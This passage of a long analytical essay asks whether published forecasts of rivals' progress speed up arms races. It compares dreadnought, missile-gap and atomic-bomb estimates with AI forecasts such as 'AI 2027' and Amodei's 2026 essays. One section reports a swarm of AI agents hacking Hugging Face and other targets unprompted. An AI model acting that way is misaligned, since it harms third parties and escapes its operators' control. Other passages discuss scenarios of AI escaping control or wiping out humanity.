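| Kennedy's warning | A danger to both superpowers | 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 | 7, counting Israel |

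Spending followed the estimates that a rival was ahead, and an agreement followed the one estimate that described a danger to all sides. The race models would predict this, but the agreement was also unusually easy for the countries that led it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly required other countries to go without the bomb, while the superpowers kept theirs and went on building more. An agreement to slow down AI would be harder for the leaders to accept, because they would have to slow down themselves.

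Yusuf finds that exaggerated projections of Soviet forces both strengthened the case for arms control and gave the American military a reason to build far more weapons than it needed for deterrence.

Checking estimates made a difference when it could be done in time. Satellites settled the missile-gap question within months and gave McNamara grounds for refusing the largest requests. In 1909 the British could find out about German ship orders and keel-layings, but not how soon the ships would be ready. According to Hansard, when an MP asked in March 1910 whether the government's own sources confirmed the official German completion dates, the minister could not say that they did. Nobody could test Japan's plan until the decade was nearly over. Checking research progress at an AI company is more like checking Japan's plan than counting missile silos, although an evaluator with access to the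 company's records can narrow the uncertainty.

In all four cases, some of the people spreading the alarm stood to gain from it. H. H. Mulliner, who had warned the Admiralty for years that German arms factories were expanding, ran a company that made naval guns. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and Convair sold them. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote a popular book urging America to respond to Japan, had co-founded AI companies. Kennedy used one alarm to win votes and another to win support for a test ban. In the three cases about a rival's lead, the people who gained from high estimates were also among the best placed to publicise them. That doesn't necessarily make them wrong, and Feigenbaum may well have believed everything he wrote.

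Four cases can't show how often public estimates speed up a race. These are famous because something large followed, and historians have less reason to write about an estimate that everybody ignored. The cases also overlap, since Kennedy and McNamara were central to two of them. None covers estimates that stayed secret, such as those of the wartime atomic projects. Sputnik and the Chinese bomb would have caused alarm without any forecast, so the effect of the forecasts is hard to separate from that of the events themselves.

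In past arms races, the decision-makers were mostly ministers and legislators, who had to justify spending in public. An AI company can order more chips without persuading a parliament, so it may respond faster and leave less evidence. A fairer test would list published estimates and trace what followed each one, whether or not it had any effect. The list would include accurate estimates, such as Germany's assurance in 1909 that it wouldn't have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912, which did little to calm the British.

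## How companies and governments responded to prominent AI forecasts

Since 2024, four American forecasts have had enough prominent readers to allow this kind of tracing. Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, and *AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a warning in September 2026, and two months later the AI Futures Project moved its date to 2027. Like the arms-race estimates, these forecasts are famous partly because people reacted to them. But many of those people had also spoken or acted beforehand, so one can check whether they changed what they said or did.

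### "Situational Awareness" and a second Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner worked on safety research at OpenAI until the company fired him in the spring of 2024. In "Situational Awareness", a series of essays, he argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher. He based this date on past growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, and assumed that developers would keep turning chatbots into agents that work on their own. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through something like the Manhattan Project. He also thought it should, because he didn't trust start-ups to keep their secrets from China.

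In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence. The proposal came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays and was close to what he wanted. Ivanka Trump, the next president's daughter, had publicly recommended the essays in September.

No commissioner seems to have publicly credited the essays, though, and the commission had other reasons to propose the same thing. Its job is to report on competition with China. The US government had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and the heads of leading AI companies were themselves predicting human-level AI within a few years. The Manhattan Project is also the first comparison most people in Washington would think of. Finding a draft of the recommendation from before June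 2024 would nearly prove that the essays didn't prompt it.

The next step is better documented. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan for an effort of this kind, cites the commission's recommendation among "growing calls for deeper government involvement". It starts from American laboratories' belief that they are about to build superintelligence, and says they "could be right". It then argues that the government must act because the laboratories are too exposed to Chinese spying. Company forecasts therefore contributed to a proposal for a national project, although the spying would have been a reason to act even if the companies had not expected superintelligence until 2035.

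In 2026 the White House left AI development to the companies and asked them to regulate themselves, nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner expected.

The essays had a clearer effect on investors. Aschenbrenner started a fund based on his forecast, and by the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. But when a fund buys a chip maker's shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller. The chip maker benefits only if its share price rises and it later raises money more cheaply, and one fund of this size can't move such prices very far.

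### What Vance took from *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research in 2027 while a Chinese rival steals its model and tries to catch up. Other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In one ending the developers slow down in time, and in the other they keep racing and AI wipes out humanity.

In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President Vance said he had read the forecast AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

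Vance favoured racing before *AI 2027* came out, so the forecast did not give him that view. Two months earlier, in February, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In his May interview with Ross Douthat he sounded, if anything, a little more open to a pause, though Douthat had raised the subject and Vance may just have been answering politely.

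Some critics thought the scenario would encourage the race it warned about. The AI researcher Saffron Huang argued soon after publication that making frightening outcomes look unavoidable makes them more likely. A related complaint is that the plot gives American readers a side to support, since the Chinese company steals from its American rival and then tries to catch up.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had partly anticipated the complaint that they made disaster look inevitable. They wrote the second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This is a fair answer to that complaint but a weaker one to the complaint about taking sides, because the United States and China race each other for most of the story with either ending.

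Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast, addressed a related question in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepts that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. But he thinks safety measures would affect America's lead so little that "even the sign is uncertain". If he is right, a reader convinced by the forecast can support safety rules without giving up on winning the race. A pause, which Douthat asked Vance about, would reduce the lead much more.

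Developers may also have treated the AI 2027 scenario as a schedule, as chip makers did with Moore's law. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. The industry was therefore behind schedule, but the scenario could still have had an effect, since without it progress might have run at, say, 60%.

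### The White House before Amodei's essay

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, a large change for one quarter. At about the same time, officials in Washington were learning what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before their release.

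The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, attributed officials' response to the Mythos model rather than to warnings. In a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), it called Mythos "a wakeup call" because the capabilities were "not theoretical anymore". The institute has publicised warnings for years, so it had some reason to credit them if it thought they had worked, though it was still guessing at officials' motives.

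The measures that followed were mild. A draft order would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models before release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, and the order he signed in June allowed 30 days. The review is voluntary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government and the leading companies agreed on another voluntary framework in August, which smaller developers resented because the government kept it private.

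All this happened before Amodei called for a slowdown, so the later White House agreement was much less of a response to him than it would seem if the history began with his essay.

### Amodei's warning and the replies to it

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and attacked other targets without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

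Amodei said he had been convinced by this incident and by AI's drastically faster progress since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors. He didn't mention anyone else's forecast as a reason, though he may have read some. By mid-August, Lifland and colleagues had published a proposal on how to pace the US frontier, and Amodei used almost the same phrase a few weeks later. He may have borrowed it from them, or others may already have been using it.

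He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an arrangement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators. He didn't want to halt development. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now thought an extra year or two would be very valuable. Christiano had made a similar argument in 2023.

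Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who head rival companies, responded favourably to Amodei. Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but pointed out that he was "not worried enough to delay going public", and that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. He thought evaluators without government backing would either end up applying for jobs at the company or be no match for its staff. Readers who discount a company's warning for such reasons may also discount the dates it forecasts.

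Trump, by contrast, responded that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) reported this approvingly in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy argued that Anthropic's slowdown plan would hold back American models that anyone can download and modify, a field in which China already leads. People had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of models, three billion times in six months.

This is about the best-documented case of a powerful reader responding to a warning with talk of racing. But Trump's administration had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan a year earlier, so the essay prompted him to repeat a position he already held. The case would be stronger evidence that forecasts speed up the race if a new programme or a larger budget had followed the post.

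### The White House Accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. It leaves the companies to police themselves, though it mentions possible future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

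The Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay and contains something like his first proposal, so he may well have influenced the text. Basu, however, presents it as Washington's answer to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet", and those failures had also led Amodei to write. If the same incidents prompted both, the Accord could have come about without the essay.

The companies kept launching products and raising money. On the day of the signing, OpenAI unveiled a personal assistant and other tools meant to make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In early June, Anthropic had already announced that it was getting closer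 to recursive self-improvement and called for the world to have the option of a temporary pause, then released Mythos to the public within days, according to Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*.

The warnings may have made little difference to spending in either direction, because companies arrange funding rounds and product launches on this scale months ahead. That is at least as plausible as the cynical view that the warnings were advertising. The one sign of restraint that Basu reports from that day was Altman's statement that OpenAI would delay its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which delays selling shares to the public but not building AI.

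### The revision of November 10

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast date to 2027 five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI had produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in the model of Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster. By this measure, the real world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

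They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
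| Keep only those runs of the project's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the methods give 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely heavily on data about one company. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

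Christiano also called for a pause, as the group had. Mowshowitz describes the project's revision and Christiano's predictions as reactions to METR's assessment. If so, the forecast didn't cause Christiano's call, even though the forecast came first. Mowshowitz says the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind and now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remain sceptical.

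In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also from November, Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He suggested laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He said a leading company can more easily pull others towards safer practices, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In his view, a company can speed up its rivals through what it builds, regardless of what it predicts.

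Less than a month has passed since the revision. If a company increased its budget because of it, outsiders would probably not know yet.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

On November 19, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed what the word meant. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

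The two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also reported that the White House had promised the talks by November. So neither METR nor the AI Futures Project can have put AI on the agenda, even though only nine days separate the November forecast from this agreement. They might have affected what the leaders said about AI, but nobody who was in the room seems to have said so.

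Amodei's essay is a slightly more plausible influence on the September agreement, which came two weeks later. But only two days after the essay, Reuters reported that both governments expected AI to feature prominently in their talks.

The agreement also had little substance. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The same government had tried to slow its rival down and agreed with it on guardrails within days, so counting only one of these actions would give a misleading picture of its response.

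### Did American forecasts start Chinese work on self-improving AI?

China is the hardest test of the claim that publishing forecasts speeds up the race. Chinese developers can't see Anthropic's internal data, so they probably learn more from its public statements than OpenAI does, and some of them could act on what they learn.

Chow's article in June seems to describe such a reaction. Anthropic's announcement about recursive self-improvement had spread widely the week before, and Chinese companies and researchers were starting to discuss AI that improves itself. But Chow also reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, had already spoken about "self-evolution" to policymakers and investors in March, at a state-backed forum. Luo expected it to be AI's main trend for the coming year and said that developers could see a workable path to it. *How China Thinks About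 AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke of his devotion to building artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek had announced that aim when it started in 2023.

The June announcement therefore didn't start this work. It may have made the work easier to fund, because a Chinese laboratory could now tell its investors that the leading American laboratory was doing the same. A record of what Chinese investors heard before and after June would help test this.

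In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies produced a five-stage roadmap called "The Last AI Built by Humans". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reported it six days after Amodei's essay, which is surely too soon for a group spread over several institutions to have written it in response. They might have begun after Anthropic's announcement in June. The roadmap could also prompt an American response if officials there read it the way foreign governments read Japan's Fifth Generation plan.

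Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to do the difficult work on alignment and security, and they plan to benefit from it. A predicted date is of little use to a fast follower compared with a released model, which it can study, query and copy features from.

### Chinese warnings about AI

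On September 8, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. By September 10, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times was passing the warning on to Chinese readers, in a report translated by Cowhig (2026).

Beijing then warned of AI's dangers but rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). On September 13, a day after Amodei published his essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published one listing six main risks. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he was worried about hostile use of AI against China's political and ideological security. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that he named Anthropic's Mythos and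 OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to important Chinese infrastructure. American companies had already built these models, and Chen feared that someone would use them against China. He wanted stronger defences, which is a reason to keep developing AI.

China's precautions against AI escaping human control began before *AI 2027*. A safety framework published under the country's internet regulator in September 2024, seven months before the forecast, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In May 2026 the regulator issued guidelines that require developers to be able to block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

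One change does look a little like American influence. The 2025 version of the framework added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before the AI seeks power. *AI 2027* had described almost exactly that sequence five months earlier. But many other people had described it too, and the British mathematician Jack Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" 61 years ago. The framework's unpublished drafts would show whether its writers had an American forecast in mind.

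### The view that China is running a different race

Several specialists think China is mostly pursuing goals other than artificial general intelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that American leaders fit each new development into a story about the approach of artificial general intelligence, while Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. China's main AI policy is accordingly called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, because of their constraints and Beijing's priorities. Thompson also quotes the researcher Zilan Qian, who points out that each country's vision of the future suits the resources it already has. Americans, who have plenty of chips, imagine software improving itself, while the Chinese, who have fewer chips but a strong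 robotics industry, expect human-level AI to come from machines that interact with the physical world.

If these specialists are right, Beijing isn't racing towards automated research, so a forecast that it will arrive in 2027 may have little effect there. The same view can also be a reason for worry, because an undecided government is easier to persuade. Thompson notes that experts are becoming less certain that Chinese laboratories aren't serious about artificial general intelligence, and Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier, thinks the laboratories are more serious than most people believe.

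Export controls make Chinese companies' responses harder to interpret. A company that builds small, cheap models may be uninterested in superintelligence, or unable to buy enough chips to pursue it. One that works on self-improving AI may be acting on an American forecast, or it may hope to make up for a lack of chips with better algorithms. The controls started before all four forecasts and have changed repeatedly since, so they could explain either choice.

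Sheehan also doubts that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive advantage over others, though he thinks the rivalry is real. Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China, it's all over. A forecast that persuades officials that the winner will take all could do more to make them race than one that only predicts superintelligence will arrive early.

### Documents that could show a cause

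The timing of these responses is more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. Vance favoured racing before he could have read *AI 2027*, Luo spoke about self-evolving AI before Anthropic's announcement, and the two governments had planned their November talks before the AI Futures Project revised its forecast. People who explained why they had changed course mostly cited a model or an incident. Forecasts could still have had a smaller effect, such as leading someone to act in June instead of September.

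The founding of OpenAI offers better evidence. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, was written privately before the decision and gives a reason for adding a competitor. But it doesn't mention a published forecast, so it shows only that an expectation about the future helped to start a new company.

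In February 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that AI is likely to kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is the most direct testimony that warnings about AI can bring in a competitor. But Altman wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, and he may have been needling a critic. His account also concerns a time when few people with money took artificial general intelligence seriously, so they could still learn something new from a warning.

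The best evidence that the 2026 forecasts had an effect would be a board paper or a ministry's budget request that cites one of them and proposes more computing power or less testing. A spending plan that changed between November 10 and the next model release would suggest an effect even if it cited no forecast. Interviews would help more if interviewers asked officials what they had read, and when, before naming any forecast, and if they also spoke to people who had decided not to join the race.

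A forecast that changed for no outside reason would be a cleaner test of whether forecasts influence companies and governments. If the AI Futures Project found an arithmetic mistake and moved its date by two years, and no new model or assessment came out that month, any response would have to be to the forecast itself.

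## Secret forecasts in the race for the atomic bomb

The best-known AI forecasts were published, so they can't show what would have happened if the forecasters had kept quiet. The race for the atomic bomb comes closer to that case, because from 1940 to 1945 governments kept secret nearly all their estimates of when and how someone could build a bomb. Historians have since read many of those estimates.

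In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split, or *fission*, released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction, which could run slowly in a power station or fast enough to explode. Hahn published almost immediately, so physicists in every country started with the same knowledge.

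### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret, and in 1935 he suggested that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because the reaction he had in mind at the time wouldn't have worked.

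Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

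Many people agreed to this. Fermi disliked it but accepted a majority decision to hold back the Columbia University group's papers. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, as did two prominent British physicists. Niels Bohr also went along, though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep it secret.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris did not agree to withhold fission results. His group had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, and on April 7 he cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in open science, but he and his colleagues also had practical reasons. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also thought that copies of unpublished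 papers passed around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union. The secret already seemed to be out, because an American news release had wrongly reported that a Washington group had beaten them to their result.

Their next paper, published on April 22, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs in two separate letters. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

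The French had published a measurement without forecasting a bomb, and they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. The alarming forecasts came from their readers and from newspapers. On April 30 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Scientists Say Bit of Uranium Could Wreck New York", according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

If Joliot-Curie had agreed, the secret would probably not have lasted long. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that after the news of fission, three scientists independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. But even a delay of four or five months would have kept the secret until the war began, when scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission anyway.

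### What American censorship kept from Germany

The United States was still neutral, and its journals kept publishing. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary, because the government would do nothing. Szilard had already withheld a paper on reactors. Fermi lost his temper but then held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that described, without his realising it, the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later called plutonium.

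Two physicists at Berkeley then published the first step on that route in June, without realizing that it was connected with fission. The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission before printing them. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject.

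Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which they never got enough of. But Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, a history of German wartime nuclear research, reports that another German physicist found the mistake and told the army's weapons office. The office accepted that very pure graphite would probably work, but judged that purifying it would cost too much and that heavy water would be cheap. So Germany had the information and made the wrong choice because of expected costs, although Fermi's result might have made graphite look worth the expense.

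Withholding Turner's paper didn't hide plutonium from Germany either. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker predicted from published work that a reactor would produce a new element usable as an explosive. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, had based his first secret reports on French, American and Danish research. In March 1941 von Weizsäcker found American physics journals in occupied Copenhagen, complete up to January 15, and photographed the most important articles.

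Soviet physicists had read much of the same material. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) proposed military work on uranium, citing recent papers mostly published abroad. The Radium Institute (1941), asked about related proposals, called the practical use of fission "a more or less distant prospect". The Soviet government therefore had both the published science and a discouraging forecast from its own experts.

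American censorship began after most of the basic ideas had been published. It probably slowed other countries a little by making them repeat measurements, but Germany and the Soviet Union were held back more by their own judgement of what was practical.

### When silence gives a secret away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and had classified their research. He wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet work and build a bomb.

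How much silence reveals depends on what else could explain it. Some American physicists, for example, had left nuclear research to work on radar. Suppose Flerov had thought there was a 25% chance of a Western bomb project. If nuclear research would disappear from the journals nine times in ten with such a project, and three times in ten with the war alone, the silence should have raised his estimate to 50%. He couldn't have learned from it how to make a bomb or when the West would have one.

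Flerov's letter probably mattered much less than espionage. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian says that Stalin ordered a small project on September 28, 1942, after intelligence arrived about German work on a bomb. Flerov was called back from the front the following year, once spies had confirmed that the West had a project. The spies also supplied technical detail that no one could infer from a missing article. Ord cites an estimate of 10,000 typed pages in all, and reports that historians often credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years.

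Censors revealed information again in August 1945, when the United States published an official account of its project. The first version mentioned by mistake that by-products can "poison" a reactor and stop it working, and the second left this out. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important. A company that redacts a report after part of it has become public risks revealing what matters in the same way.

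### A British forecast reaches Washington and Moscow

Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the type useful for a bomb. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons inside a casing that reflected neutrons back. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a pound or two of uranium-235 would be enough. They sent their estimate to the British government in secret instead of to a journal, so only Perrin's discouraging figure was public.

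The government set up a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to check it. The committee (1941) reported that it had started "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb could be built and was likely to be decisive. Some of its estimates were too optimistic.

| | MAUD estimate, 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in a bomb | About 25 lb | About 113 lb in the Hiroshima bomb, more than it needed |
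| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the separation plant | £5 million | More than 40 times as much in the United States |
| Date | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | Hiroshima bomb dropped in August 1945 |

The committee added that even if the war ended first, "no nation would care to risk" being without such a weapon. Churchill decided to go ahead. He might well have hesitated if he had known the real cost, since Britain was already paying for a war.

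American scientists were working mainly on nuclear power. The official in charge, Lyman Briggs, filed the British findings without showing them to his scientists. According to Ord, little happened until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain, discovered this, and told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. But OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a US government history, notes that Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had received a draft in July, just after a disappointing report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Bush briefed President Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt told him to explore the idea. In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission explosives might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years.

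The United States entered the war in December, which would have increased weapons spending anyway, but the British forecast best explains why so much of the money went to the bomb. The American project spent $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. The forecast persuaded American officials who had the money but doubted that the bomb was feasible, much like the undecided firm that enters a race after a small change in its estimate.

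A summary also reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, through John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked for a British minister. The Soviet government may have had it slightly before American scientists did, but took no action. German troops were approaching Moscow, and a bomb that might take years to build could hardly stop them. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the British and Americans were probably trying to trick the Soviet Union into pursuing a costly dead end. Rivals may distrust even a stolen forecast, much as they do a published one, because they suspect it is meant to mislead them.

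About a year later Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen to lead the Soviet project, read the British report and concluded that a bomb was "much more feasible than we had thought", in Holloway's paraphrase. But the project remained small. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved over 600,000 people. The leaked forecast helped start Soviet work, but Stalin did not fund it on that scale until the bomb had been demonstrated.

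### Germany decides it can't be done in time

On December 5, 1941, two days before Pearl Harbor, the German army's weapons office called in the directors of the institutes working on uranium. For the first time it asked when nuclear weapons would be ready and whether they could decide the war. Germany's advance into Russia was failing, and the army needed weapons it could use soon.

A report in February 1942 estimated that a bomb would take 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, a range that includes the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. But separating uranium-235 would be very hard, and nobody could test the plutonium route until a reactor was running. The office concluded that no country could win the war with nuclear weapons and handed the project to a civilian research council.

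That forecast was right about the war in Europe, which ended three months before Hiroshima. It was also partly self-fulfilling, because Germany's chance of building a bomb depended on money that the army had just decided not to spend. The project immediately lost priority. The army drafted von Weizsäcker and another senior scientist, and their colleagues had to use personal connections to get them back.

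The scientists then had to persuade other officials that their work mattered. On June 4 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that reactors might one day lead to explosives millions of times more powerful than existing ones. When Speer asked how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. The army had already made the more important decision, although the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* says Germany gave up the idea of a bomb because of Heisenberg's doubts at this meeting.

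Heisenberg later said that he and his colleagues had been afraid to ask for much because they might be ordered to build bomb factories. In an interview published by Stadt Haigerloch, the town where he was building his last reactor when the war ended, he said they had known that a bomb would take more than two or three years. After the war, he had good reason to present himself as reluctant. Funding for reactor research continued, so the pessimistic forecast kept the German programme small without ending it. By one estimate, about 1,000 people in total worked on it, compared with more than 125,000 on the American project at its peak.

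News of a rival hadn't changed the army's mind. In September 1941 von Weizsäcker had passed the army a Swedish newspaper report of an Allied bomb project, and had told the education ministry that the Americans were ahead in nuclear physics. Heisenberg also argued for his research by telling Speer that Germany could hardly abandon a subject on which so many of America's best laboratories were working. This helped keep the research going, but it didn't persuade anyone to build the factories a bomb would have needed.

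### The American project after the German threat faded

Eighteen days after Heisenberg's talk to Speer, the American physicist Arthur Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence to support this. He assumed that the Germans were as clever as the Americans and had reached the same conclusion. The Germans were about as clever, but had judged the job too difficult. The warning also helped Compton, who wanted his own project to go faster.

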